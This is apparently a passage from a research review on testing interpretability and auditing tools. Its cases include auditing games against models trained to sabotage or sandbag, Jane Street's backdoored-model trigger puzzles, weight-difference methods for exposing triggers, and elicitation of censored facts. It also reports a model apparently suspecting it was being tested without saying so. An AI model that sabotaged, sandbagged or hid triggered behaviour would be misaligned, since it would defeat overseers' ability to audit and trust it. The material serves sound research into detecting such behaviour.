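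After learning the answers, the researchers found that sparse autoencoders and some other methods looked promising. Taylor and colleagues warn that this isn't strong evidence that the blue team could have won with these methods. During the game, the team would have had to choose the right methods and settings in limited time, without knowing what results to expect.

An auditor at Anthropic did much better in January 2026. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work and added two harmless models to the test. An AI agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. A human researcher then had two hours to review the results, and he classified all five models correctly.

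In its own report, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but lost it when summarizing thousands of them. The researcher found this evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. The saboteurs had no training in hiding their behaviour, which probably explains much of the difference from the sandbagging game. The audit relied on behaviour alone, so it provides little evidence about white-box tools.

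### Jane Street's puzzles

Jane Street, a trading firm, published a network with all its weights and invited people to work out what it did. The network output 0 for almost every input. A university student named Alex noticed that the weights were all whole numbers, so somebody must have designed the network by hand. He worked out that the last two layers compared a 16-byte value with a fixed target, but couldn't see how the other layers produced that value.

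Alex simplified the network from about 2 million nodes to 75,000 and ran programs to search for a suitable input, but they found none. He then reasoned that the puzzle's designer must have chosen something solvable that resisted brute force, probably a hash function. The widths of the layers repeated 32 times, and he learned from ChatGPT that many common hash functions work in 32 blocks. He compared the network's values with those of several hash functions, and MD5 matched. The target was the hash of two English words, which he found by trying pairs from a large word list.

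He also spent two days on a bug that gave wrong hashes for inputs longer than 32 characters. The bug was really in the network, but the designers hadn't known about it, so an answer key written in advance would not have included it. The reasoning that led him to hash functions wouldn't work on an ordinary trained model, because nobody designs those to be solvable.

In February 2026, Jane Street set a harder puzzle with three altered versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and a much smaller warm-up model. Each had a hidden trigger that changed its behaviour. tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, summarizes the official results:

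- About 15 people solved the warm-up. The first 15 digits of pi made the model recite the golden ratio in English.
- Three people solved model 1. Its trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules. The model responded by working out the next board.
- Nobody fully identified the triggers for models 2 and 3.

The warm-up model often responded to any mention of pi, so it had learned a broader trigger than Jane Street intended. An entrant who reported the trigger as "questions about pi" would have been more accurate than the answer key.

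Entrants could compare the altered models with the public originals. One method exaggerates the difference between them:

new weights = original + α × (altered − original)

When α is greater than 1, a planted behaviour may appear without its trigger. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon describes how setting α above 1 made the warm-up model recite the golden ratio. An automated search for inputs that produced the same output then led to pi.

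The same approach gave a wrong answer for model 1, although the proposed trigger had passed sensible controls. The search found no comparable trigger in the original DeepSeek model, or when the researchers swapped outputs between the altered models. These controls suggest that the trigger was specific to model 1, but not that Jane Street had planted it. As zxsimon notes, the researchers had no principled way to distinguish planted behaviour from ordinary quirks and side effects of exaggerating the weights.

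*Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reported triggers for all three large models after six weeks of work with Claude and more than 5,000 logged tests. Kruger's main evidence was that each supposed trigger made a model agree to write "I hate you" 100 times, which it normally refused to do. After Jane Street published its results on May 12, he added a correction acknowledging that he was wrong about all three. The models had only been playing the roles he gave them.

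Kruger had come close to solving model 1. His analysis of its altered weights turned up many dots and capital Os, the characters that make up a Game of Life board. He dismissed them as noise and pursued "October" instead, partly because he had looked up the puzzle creators' interests and found a paper about date-based triggers. Another entrant gave similar characters to Google's Gemini, which soon suggested the Game of Life.

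### Contests without a planted answer

Bau Lab's *Max of List* (2026), one of a series of monthly puzzles, told solvers that two small transformers find the largest number in a list with 100% accuracy, and asked how they do it. The easier model has one attention layer and handles single digits. The other has two layers and receives the tens and ones of each number separately, so it must combine them. Solvers submitted a notebook explaining the algorithms. This avoids the difficulty with Casper's transformer, because solvers don't have to recover a rule that the network may not have learned. But the models learned their mechanisms in training and nobody planted them, so judges have no known mechanism to check a persuasive notebook against.

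The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* uses much larger models, which were entered in a competition to solve olympiad mathematics problems. For each problem, a method must decide whether a model's answer is robust or depends on a spurious pattern. The organisers assign labels by changing the problems and checking how the models respond. A model labelled "robust" has passed these checks but could still rely on a pattern they didn't test. If the same few models often get the same label, a method might also score well by recognising the model instead of examining its reasoning. Entries closed on October 25, 2026, and the organisers scheduled a workshop for December 11.

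### Comparing the results

| Test | Result | Time spent | Help given to analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper's image network | Rule and mechanism found | About 24 hours, plus checks | The image used in the rule |
| Casper's transformer | Mechanism found, but not the rule | About 24 hours, plus checks | The correct label for every input |
| Secret trojans | 15 of 20 guesses right | Contest open for six months | The wrong answer each trigger caused |
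| 2025 auditing game | 3 of 4 teams succeeded | – | For three teams, the training data |
| Sandbagging game | 1 of 5 models right, then 2 of 5 | 160 person-hours, then 80 more | A weaker model known to be harmless |
| Saboteur game | 5 of 5 models right | 2 hours, after automated tests | Models that didn't hide their behaviour |
| Jane Street's model 1 | 3 entrants succeeded | Six weeks for one unsuccessful entrant | The original model for comparison |

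These success rates aren't directly comparable, because some count teams and others count models or guesses. An open contest can also make a problem look easier than it is. Kruger puts entrants in Jane Street's contest at about 100, so roughly 3% solved model 1. If 100 entrants each had an independent 3% chance, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time, but a company that hired one analyst with the same chance would get no answer about 97% of the time.

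Hints can help analysts detect an alteration without helping them describe it. In one round run by Balappanawar and colleagues, the altered image classifier labelled any picture with a red triangle in the corner as a truck. One method picked the altered network from a pair 82% of the time, and 100% of the time when a hint let the blue team concentrate on trucks, but it never reconstructed the triangle.

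Knowing that a puzzle exists is also a hint, though not always a useful one. It helped Alex guess that he was looking for a hash function. It also encouraged Jane Street's later entrants to treat any odd response as a possible sign of a trigger. For example, tushard found that adding "Current year: 2025." to model 1's instructions made the model write less secure login code. The effect was repeatable and disappeared without the colon, but it was unrelated to the planted trigger.

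AI models were most useful for suggesting answers that a person could quickly check, such as a hash function or the Game of Life. They were less reliable at weighing evidence. Anthropic's agent lost track of clear signs of sabotage, and a panel of AI models that Kruger consulted encouraged him to test dates. Newer agents may do better, but the answers may be in their training data, which is also a risk with *Pando*'s published rules. Jane Street didn't disclose the triggers for models 2 and 3 when it announced the winners, so those models could still be used to test newer agents.

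## Later scientific discoveries as the answer key

Contest organisers can mark an entry because they know what they put into the model. For knowledge that people don't have yet, later research sometimes supplies the answer key. Suppose a model's training data stop at the end of 2008, and an analyst extracts the claim that a certain compound converts heat into electricity well. If a laboratory confirms this in 2012, the analyst found something the older literature didn't state.

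Checking extracted knowledge against later discoveries is close to what microscope AI is for, but a failure is hard to interpret because the model may never have contained the answer. Some discoveries follow from combining published results, while others depend on a new instrument or a lucky accident and could not be found in any older data.

### Predicting materials from old abstracts

The closest early case comes from materials science. Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, used Word2vec, a small network that learns a vector of 200 numbers for each word by predicting which words appear near it. They trained it on about 1.5 million abstracts and gave it no chemistry. The vectors still supported arithmetic such as

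ferromagnetic − NiFe + IrMn ≈ antiferromagnetic

which correctly matches two alloys with their types of magnetism.

Chemical formulas also have word vectors, so the researchers could rank materials by how closely those vectors matched the one for "thermoelectric", the term for materials that turn heat into electricity. They kept only materials that had never appeared in an abstract with that word or a related one. Such a material can still rank highly through indirect links. For example, CsAgGa₂Se₄ tends to appear near "chalcogenide" and "band gap". Many good thermoelectrics are chalcogenides, and most need a band gap, a range of energies that electrons in the material can't have.

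Tshitoyan and colleagues tested the predictions by training 18 versions of the network, with cutoffs from 2001 to 2018. They took the top 50 materials from each and checked which ones later papers mentioned alongside a thermoelectric term. Within five years, the predicted materials were eight times as likely to be mentioned this way as randomly chosen unstudied materials, but only three times as likely as random materials with a band gap. Much of the lead therefore comes from favoring materials with a band gap, a requirement any specialist knows. Comparing each prediction with a material from the same chemical family might shrink the lead further.

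The top five predictions from abstracts published before 2009 show what counted as a hit:

| Material | What happened later |
|---|---|
| CuGaTe₂ | Reported in 2012, and among the best thermoelectrics known by 2019 |
| ReS₂ | Suggested as a good thermoelectric after 8–9 years |
| CdIn₂Te₄ | Suggested as a good thermoelectric after 8–9 years |
| HgZnTe | Not studied by 2019 |
| SmInO₃ | Not studied by 2019 |

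The last two contain toxic or expensive elements, so researchers may have avoided them for reasons other than performance. In the main test, a material counted as a hit if anyone had studied it as a thermoelectric, even if it turned out to be a poor one. Physics calculations provide separate evidence of quality. Among candidates with calculated data, the top ten had an average power factor (an important part of thermoelectric performance) 3.6 times that of all candidates and 2.4 times that of known thermoelectrics.

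Some predictions were also less new than they seemed. The researchers searched the wider literature for the first 150 predictions made from their full collection of papers and found that 48 had already been studied. Some hits in the historical tests may likewise have been known before the cutoff.

The ranking by Tshitoyan and colleagues is weak evidence that a tool can find knowledge a model doesn't already show in its output. They read the word vectors from the network's weights, but Word2vec learns to predict which words occur together, and the ranking is close to that prediction. They also chose the word "thermoelectric", so they already knew what property to look for.

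### Language models with old cutoffs

Decades of later discoveries could serve as the answer key for a model trained only on old text. Researchers have recently built several such models. The table includes a modern model for comparison, and the last column shows accuracy on easy multiple-choice science questions, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Text ends | Parameters (billions) | Training text (billions of tokens) | Science questions (%) |
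|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 22 | 36.7 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 54 | 43.3 |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 260 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | – | 77.4 |

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest of the three old models. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on web text. The twin does better on standard tests. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halves the gap, and the researchers suspect that badly scanned text explains part of the rest.

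They measured how surprising talkie found nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the text) / length in bytes

Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off. Levine and colleagues also want to test whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter or Turing's theory of computation. So far they have only given these models examples of Python programs and asked for new ones. The correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, talkie changed a plus sign to a minus, which turned a function that encodes text into one that decodes it.

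In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM and tested it for leakage, meaning knowledge from after the cutoff. They collected 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and used two tests. The first measures surprise, as with talkie. The old models' surprise rose for events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's stayed fairly flat, which suggests that the later events aren't simply harder for any model to predict. The second test asks what an event was and when it happened, using 1,744 events that a modern model could identify. A correct answer shows historical knowledge if the event happened before 1913 and is a sign of leakage if it happened later.

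Surprise is a rough measure because it rises with unfamiliar words as well as unfamiliar events. It can help show that a cutoff is real, but a description of a computer could score high on surprise even if the model contains most of the ideas needed to invent one.

The GPT-1900 project comes closer to testing discovery. To make *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the developer trained the model further on physics texts, then rewarded it for reasoning about observations that 19th-century physics couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay. This version scored 0.58 on a physics test, and a later one did better. The result is hard to interpret because whoever designs the rewards knows how physicists resolved these contradictions, so the rewards could guide a model towards answers that its original text didn't contain. The model card also gives no score from before this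 training.

All of these projects ask the models questions or measure how they predict text. None of them reads discoveries from the models' internals.

### Keeping the future out

Even a small amount of later text in the training data can spoil the test, because one modern footnote might state the discovery. Levine and colleagues filtered their training text for anachronisms, but an earlier version of talkie still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and New Deal laws. The current version also contains some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard GPT-1900 model was trained on some text from after 1900, so its developer trained a separate version without it.

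Luo and colleagues list several sources of leakage, including library stamps, catalogue entries and notes by later editors. Fine-tuning a model to hold conversations can add more leakage, because researchers usually rely on modern examples or modern AI judges. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues allowed only responses whose words came from the historical source passage, apart from a short list of common words such as "the".

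Telling a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't work reliably, though it would take far fewer resources. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, asked Llama 3.3 whether historical events had ever occurred, after telling it to assume a cutoff no later than the year of the event. With a basic instruction, the model correctly answered "no" 72% of the time. The best prompt raised this to 90% by having the model first restate its cutoff and recall relevant facts from before it.

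Indirect questions, where later events affected the answer but weren't mentioned in the question, were harder. GPT-4o succeeded on 51% of them with the basic instruction and 66% with the best prompt. Telling it to think step by step lowered its success rate to 25%, possibly because reasoning brought up facts from after the cutoff. Even a perfect prompt wouldn't be enough for white-box tests, because the later knowledge would still be in the model's weights, where a tool could find it.

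Hindsight can also look like scientific judgement. In an experiment from *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, a 20-billion-parameter model had to choose which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the existing theory. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's theory of the aether, an undetectable medium that was supposed to carry light. The researchers used three historical episodes and two invented ones, and ran each 12 times with the real names and 12 times with every name replaced. Guessing would score 50%.

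| Episode | Correct with names (%) | Correct with names replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Relativity or the aether | 100 | 100 |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary crystals grown together | 100 | 50 |
| Dark energy or dust | 67 | 42 |
| Two made-up episodes | 83 | 25 |
| All five | 87 | 48 |

A third condition, which also removed the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data, gave 53%. The relativity result held after the renaming because the formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. The researchers conclude that the model behaved as if it was recalling the episodes instead of judging them.

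That explanation fits the historical episodes better than the invented ones. The model can't have remembered the outcomes of invented episodes, yet its accuracy on them fell even more. Names also carry meaning, so replacing them may have removed information the model needed to judge the episodes without relying on memory. The experiment is still a good reason to be suspicious of high scores on famous discoveries, but it doesn't separate memory from understanding as clearly as the overall figures suggest.

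### Backtesting scientific questions

Financial traders test a strategy on past data before using it, which they call backtesting. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, proposes doing the same with systems that suggest research questions:

1. Choose a cutoff date and collect the literature published before it.
2. Have the system generate questions from that literature alone.
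3. Freeze the questions before anyone looks at later papers.
4. Collect the later literature separately.
5. Retrieve the eight later papers most similar to each question.
6. Have a judge decide whether those papers answered the question, partly addressed it, posed it without resolving it, or ignored it. The judge separately decides whether the question's premise held up.

The first trial covered the atmospheres of planets around other stars, with a cutoff at the end of 2020. Of ten questions, later papers answered two, partly addressed seven and left one open. One of the answered questions asked whether the planet HD 209458b had as little water as a published study had reported. Later analyses found a normal amount, so the question had pointed to a mistake in the literature.

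Later papers engage with most reasonable questions, so ten out of ten is less impressive than it sounds. In a larger trial, later papers at least partly engaged with 73% of questions from random templates and 96% of those from a language model that the researcher simply prompted. At those rates, all ten questions in a set would get some attention about 4% of the time for the templates and 66% for the prompted model. Mao doesn't claim that the ten-question trial beat the alternatives, and estimates that showing an advantage would take about 209 questions per system.

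Hindsight may also have entered through the editing. In *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) explains that a human editor rewrote three of the questions, including one specifically for the historical test. One question in the published summary is whether observations by the James Webb Space Telescope have confirmed predictions made before its launch, which took place about a year after the cutoff.

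The larger trials are more informative. Later papers answered 39% of the questions from systems that started from the structure of the evidence, such as conflicts between papers, compared with 15% of those from the prompted language model. Later papers also refuted the premises of 13% of the systems' questions and none of the language model's. Mao repeated the comparison with four cutoff dates between 2010 and 2024. The language model couldn't have seen any papers from after the last cutoff in training, yet later papers answered about the same share of its questions as they did for the earlier cutoffs. Training on later papers apparently helped the model choose popular topics, but not questions that researchers would resolve.

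Marking the answers was also hard. Two people who independently judged 90 cases had an agreement score of only 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Frontier models agreed with one another at 0.60, so comparing only models would have made the marking seem much more reliable than it was. The comparisons between systems held up under three different judges, but the percentages depend on who does the marking. To remove hindsight altogether, Mao froze 200 further questions in August 2026, to be marked against papers published from 2027 to 2030.

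### How much could a model contain?

If nobody knows what an older model contains, it would help to know what makes it more likely to contain discoveries. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) connects this to monofacts, facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 3,000 of 10,000 examples are monofacts, a standard estimate is that about 30% of further examples would be new. A model that reflects this uncertainty will generate some statements that were not in its training data, and any discovery would have to be among these.

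Uzunoglu and colleagues prove a limit on the probability that a model's output is a discovery. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the data grow, it is

P(discovery) ≤ β × (m + e)

Here m is the share of monofacts, e measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and β is the highest chance that any plausible unseen statement is true. With m = 0.30, e = 0.05 and β = 0.5, at most 17.5% of the model's statements would be discoveries. The same theory also predicts false statements. If a fifth of a model's plausible new statements are true, there will be four false ones for every discovery.

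The researchers tested this by fine-tuning two models on sets of 10,000 known materials, varying the share of monofacts, which are materials whose combination of elements appeared only once. The models then had to name materials that were added to a public database after the models' training data ended. Models trained with more monofacts found more of these later materials. This also held when every training set had the same number of different combinations, so variety alone doesn't explain it. Repeating the same data three or five times removed the trend. A second experiment, on changes to DNA sequences, gave similar results.

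The tasks gave the models a lot of help. For each material, the models received its elements, its target properties and a description of its crystal structure, so they had to work out the formula but didn't have to choose what to look for. Uzunoglu and colleagues also measured only what the models wrote. A model could represent a relationship internally without it appearing in the output, so the limit doesn't cover what an analyst might extract from activations.

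For extraction, the theory is most useful as a warning about false claims. If a model's true and false guesses come from the same part of its knowledge, a tool that reads both accurately will report both. An analyst's false claim may therefore be a correct reading of something false in the model. A test with planted content could detect this, but a test scored against later discoveries can't.

### What an interpretability version would need

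An analyst could combine these designs by extracting claims from a model's internals, sealing them, and waiting for later research to test them. The claims would have to be specific enough to be proven wrong, such as a predicted range for a compound's power factor. A claim like "This compound has promising electrical properties" would be too vague, because it could match almost any later paper.

Blinding is harder than in a contest, because the analyst must not know the later science. Anyone examining talkie today has heard of helicopters and nuclear fission, and any modern AI model used to label talkie's SAE features has been trained on text about them. One solution is to use another model trained only on old text as the analyst, but the existing ones are probably too weak. A cleaner approach would be to study a current model and seal the claims now, as Mao did with questions, but the results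 would take years.

The experimenters also need a base rate for the claims. For each claim, they should write a matched one that is about as specific and plausible, on a topic that gets about as much attention, and have judges score both without knowing which is which. The same analyst should also produce a second set of claims using only black-box access, since an analyst can get predictions from a language model just by asking it.

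Suppose 20 of 100 extracted claims come true, compared with 12 of 100 matched ones. A gap at least this large would appear about one time in eight even if extraction added nothing, so a few striking successes like CuGaTe₂ wouldn't be enough to show that it helped. If the true rates were 20% and 12%, the experimenters would need about 330 claims in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

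Experimenters need to count both extracted claims that turn out false and discoveries that the analyst never extracted. False claims should be counted separately from claims that nobody tested, such as the prediction about SmInO₃. To count the missed discoveries, someone who hasn't seen the claims has to list the field's important discoveries after the waiting period. Otherwise, the experimenters might remember only the discoveries that match a claim.

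A modern twin could help explain why a tool fails. If the tool finds fission in the twin but not in talkie, talkie probably doesn't represent it, or represents it in a form the tool can't read. If the tool finds it in neither, the tool is more likely to be at fault. Experimenters could also implant a few later discoveries in a copy of the old model to check whether the tool can detect them, though implanted facts may be easier to find than ones the model inferred.

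None of the projects described here has run the full test. Tshitoyan and colleagues had dated predictions, a base rate and a measure of later success, but they tested something close to the network's own output and had no separate list of discoveries that the network missed. The old language models and the backtesting protocol supply most of the other parts. Somebody may have combined these parts in work that isn't widely known, but there is no established hit rate for discoveries that an analyst reads from a language model's internals.

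## Whether success on planted tests predicts success on other models

Most of the evidence about extraction tools comes from models prepared for testing them. Researchers could check whether this evidence predicts performance on unprepared models by running the same tools on both kinds of model and comparing the rankings. They would need more than a handful of tools, because four tools would fall into the same order by chance one time in 24. They would also need many models of each kind, since scores on a single model are noisy. Even if the rankings matched perfectly, the best tool might still be too weak to use.

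Ordinary models with known answers are harder to get because researchers have to extract something from a model that nobody altered for a test and confirm it by other means. They have published only a few such cases.

### Ordinary models with checkable answers

Chinese developers train their language models to avoid the truth about some political topics, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models learned about these events from ordinary text, and people elsewhere can look up the facts. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested tools on two such models from the Qwen3 family. They chose 90 questions that the models often answered falsely. For the answer key, they collected more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model's responses and had another model check them.

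The censored models contained many of the facts. Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller model gave 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, it gave 73%. The fine-tuning data didn't mention the sensitive topics, so the extra facts must have already been in the model.

Two techniques that work on planted secrets, having the model continue raw text and prefilling its answer, also drew more facts out of the Qwen3 models. A third, having the model write the user's next message, had worked well on some planted secrets but made the Qwen3 models' answers less truthful than they were with no technique.

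Sparse autoencoders had also helped with planted secrets, but Casademunt and colleagues found no good evidence that they helped with censored facts. Most of the features the researchers examined only reflected words already in the text. Probes did better at a related task, detecting which of the models' answers were false, even though the probes' training data had nothing to do with China. But asking a censored model whether its own answer was accurate, while presenting the answer as another model's, worked at least as well as the probes and almost as well as asking an uncensored model.

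The two best black-box techniques also worked on three much larger censored models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters. The researchers didn't try white-box tools on these models because of their size. The result is good evidence that some ways of questioning a model transfer to larger ones, but it doesn't show that tools for reading activations do. The facts involved are also ones the models can already put into words, so microscope AI would not need to extract them from activations.

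In Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders, a white-box tool, to look for causes of worrying behaviour. The autoencoders' descriptions suggested that Claude sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers supported their findings with independent methods, such as other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts.

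This is some evidence of transfer, because the same kind of tool had beaten others on a planted auditing test. However, the researchers presented selected cases, which don't show how often the tool misled them, and nobody can independently check what Claude believed. When Karvonen and colleagues tested such tools on ordinary behaviours with recorded outcomes, the tools added nothing beyond reading the transcript. The results are compatible, because a tool might reveal that a model suspects it is being tested without helping anyone predict how an edited prompt will change its behaviour.

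### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Planted content may be easy to read because of how researchers put it there. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts or a secret word, some had become generally misaligned after training on bad advice, and one had acquired a love of cats from lists of numbers. The researchers compared each model with its original:

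1. They ran both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences over all the samples.
3. They translated each average difference into words.
4. They added a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated prompts.

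The words for the cat-loving model included "cat" and "kitty". In the fourth step, a model trained on risky financial advice promoted high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

The researchers gave these results to an AI agent, which could also send five prompts to the models. It identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of the models. An agent with only black-box access did so in 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first agent gave a detailed and mostly correct description for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the black-box agent.

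Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can reduce its errors by leaning towards cakes whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activations that lay along the average difference with the original model's values. As expected, three models then got worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. Two of them also got better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that the constant lean had made those predictions worse. The result for the third was unclear because its activations had changed so much overall.

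Adding unrelated web text to the training data weakened the traces. One unrelated sample for every ten about the planted facts made a large difference, and with equal amounts of each, the agents no longer reliably identified even the broad subject. In one model, though, the extra text also considerably weakened the planted facts.

This method detected little or no trace of ordinary conversational training. The researchers also compared some narrowly fine-tuned models with versions from before any conversational training, so the difference included the effects of both kinds of training. The agent still identified the narrow subject about equally well. Its high score on planted content is therefore a poor predictor of how well the method would detect what a frontier model learns from broad and varied data.

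### The same habit, trained in different ways

*The Model Organism Lottery* suggests that it will be difficult to find one realistic way to train test models, which might be enough if artificial traces were the only problem. Its 61 test models have about a billion parameters each and were trained from either OLMo 2 or Gemma 3. Each has one of three harmless quirks: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines when discussing the military.

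The researchers used seven training methods. Six came from three kinds of training, each done with and without an equal amount of unrelated data: fine-tuning on example conversations, fine-tuning on synthetic documents, and training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For the seventh, the integrated method, they took the stage of OLMo's original training that used preferred and rejected answers, changed some of the pairs to fit the quirk, and repeated it. This method is meant to resemble how a quirk might arise during a model's normal development.

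A stronger quirk is probably easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Most had rates within six percentage points of the integrated version's. They also checked that the quirks rarely appeared in unrelated conversations, and excluded some submarine models from the main results because an analyst could often guess their quirk from ordinary output.

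The researchers then tried four tools: activation oracles, steering with activation differences, the logit lens, and the Jacobian lens, which corrects the logit lens for how representations change between layers.

A language model that hadn't been told the quirk had to infer it from the output of each of the first two tools. The test for the two lenses was easier because a judge that had been told the quirk counted relevant words.

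The tools' success varied widely between models with the same quirk at the same strength. A training method that made one quirk easy to read could make another hard to read, and the ranking of methods sometimes differed between OLMo and Gemma. Repeating the cake training with the data in a different order made little difference, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the variation. Submarine models trained on synthetic examples were also harder to read than those trained on examples from existing data.

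The researchers also made 96 further models by distillation, in which a new model learns a quirk by imitating the answers of one that already has it. These are the average success rates for activation oracles:

| How the model acquired its quirk | Oracle success (%) |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1 |
| Direct training, integrated method only | 10.8 |
| Distillation, all teachers | 16.3 |
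| Distillation from models trained on conversations | 28.9 |
| Distillation from models trained on documents | 21.7 |
| Distillation from models trained on added preference pairs | 6.0 |
| Distillation from integrated models | 4.8 |

On average, the oracles succeeded 2.5 times as often on directly trained models as on distilled ones. This may be because the original training data had an unnatural style. Distilled models learn the quirk from the teacher's ordinary answers instead.

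Mixing in unrelated data didn't reliably make quirks harder to read, which conflicts with Minder and colleagues' results. In eight comparisons between OLMo models, it clearly lowered the oracles' success in two, raised it in two, and made little difference in four. The conflict may come partly from how strongly the models learned the planted content. Minder and colleagues added other text to the same planted documents, which also weakened the planted facts somewhat, whereas the later study adjusted the training to keep the quirks equally strong. The studies also used some different tools. With the logit lens, which both used, mixing did tend to make quirks harder to read in the later study, although many of the scores were too low to interpret.

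These experiments show that a tool's score on one set of planted models may be a poor predictor of its score on another. AuditBench's results with larger models suggest the same, but the behaviours were not matched for strength. It is less clear which training method gives the best prediction for ordinary models. The distilled models were harder to read, but that doesn't make them more realistic, and the integrated method changed only one stage of training. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the quirks were simple.

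The researchers recommend testing each tool on models made in several ways, including distillation, and reporting how strongly each model shows its quirk. This would at least show which tools depend on how a model was made. Someone would still have to compare the results with those from ordinary models to find out which ones carry over.

### Does failure on an easy test rule out success on a hard one?

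Pando and InterpBench argue that a tool that fails on their easy tests won't solve harder problems. This argument holds only if the planted test is easier in every way that affects the tool. If it is easier in three ways and harder in a fourth, the fourth could be the reason the tool failed.

Differences in scale usually make the planted test easier. A larger model has more activations to search and probably represents more things, and training a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle for it takes more computing power. But a more capable model may represent a concept more clearly or describe it better. For example, oracles recovered invented facts about people more than twice as often from Claude Haiku 3.5 as from smaller open models.

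Older and weaker networks can be harder to read than newer ones. In an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata writes that researchers found almost no understandable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier on which the field did much of its first work. He blames problems in the network's design, made worse by weak tools, rather than overlapping features, which were the usual explanation. He reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret when the network is given later design improvements, with no change in size or training data.

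If he is right, failure on InceptionV1 made researchers too pessimistic about later networks. He believes researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. But he calls this a working hypothesis, and when a neuron looks easy to interpret, its interpretation still hasn't been tested against planted content. Understanding individual neurons is also different from recovering a theory that depends on thousands of them.

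Model diffing makes many planted tests much easier, but it can't help with knowledge that a model learned in its first round of training, because the only earlier version has random weights. The strongest results in *The Model Organism Lottery* generally came from diffing, so failure with diffing is strong evidence against a tool, more so than failure without it.

Planted content can also be unnatural in ways that make it harder to find. Analysts often use a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model, so the autoencoder may have no direction for content planted later. This problem wouldn't arise with something the original model already knew. Fine-tuning can also damage a model, which may partly explain the logit lens's poor results in Pando.

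A scientific theory is harder to recover completely than the single word hidden in a planted test, because there is more to find, but it may be easier to start on, because its parts constrain one another. An analyst who learns that a force falls to a quarter when the distance doubles and to a ninth when it triples can guess the rest of the law, whereas an arbitrary word gives the analyst nothing to reason from.

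Failure on a planted test best predicts failure on other models when researchers know why the method failed. For example, a method that fails because it can't separate features that always occur together should also fail on any ordinary model with such features. A low average score on a benchmark doesn't show why the method failed, so it doesn't support as firm a prediction. Likewise, success on a planted test predicts success on another model only if the planted test was at least as hard in every relevant way.

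### Knowledge that a model may not contain

Even a tool that worked as well on other models as on planted tests could recover only what a model had learned. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue in *From Observation to Insight* that this is the main obstacle to using interpretability for scientific discovery. They point out that interpretability explains the model, and that a model trained only to predict may not have learned how the world produces the data.

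Posner and colleagues give examples of success and failure. In models of proteins, sparse autoencoders have found features that correspond to known structures, such as the sites where proteins bind to other molecules. Models of gene activity in single cells look less promising. Their attention patterns reflect which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes control others, and the models don't beat simpler methods at predicting what happens when scientists disturb a gene. The third example is the orbit model, which predicted the motion of planets accurately without learning Newton's law. They conclude that researchers should design training to encourage models to learn reusable mechanisms, because they can't extract mechanisms that a model never learned.

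Attention doesn't reliably show what a deep network computes, so the failed predictions are better evidence about the gene models than attention is. The orbit example is also more complicated than it appears in the argument, because Liu and colleagues could read forces almost perfectly from a model trained only to predict, after they limited its input to the recent past.

Planted tests mostly remove this uncertainty, because experimenters usually confirm that the model learned the content before anyone looks for it. The chance of extracting a discovery from an ordinary model is

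P(success) = P(the model contains it) × P(the analyst finds it, if the model contains it)

A good planted test estimates only the chance that a tool will find a theory the model contains. If a tool finds 60% of planted theories and works equally well on a medical model, but there is only a 20% chance that the medical model contains the theory a researcher wants, the overall chance of success is only 12%.

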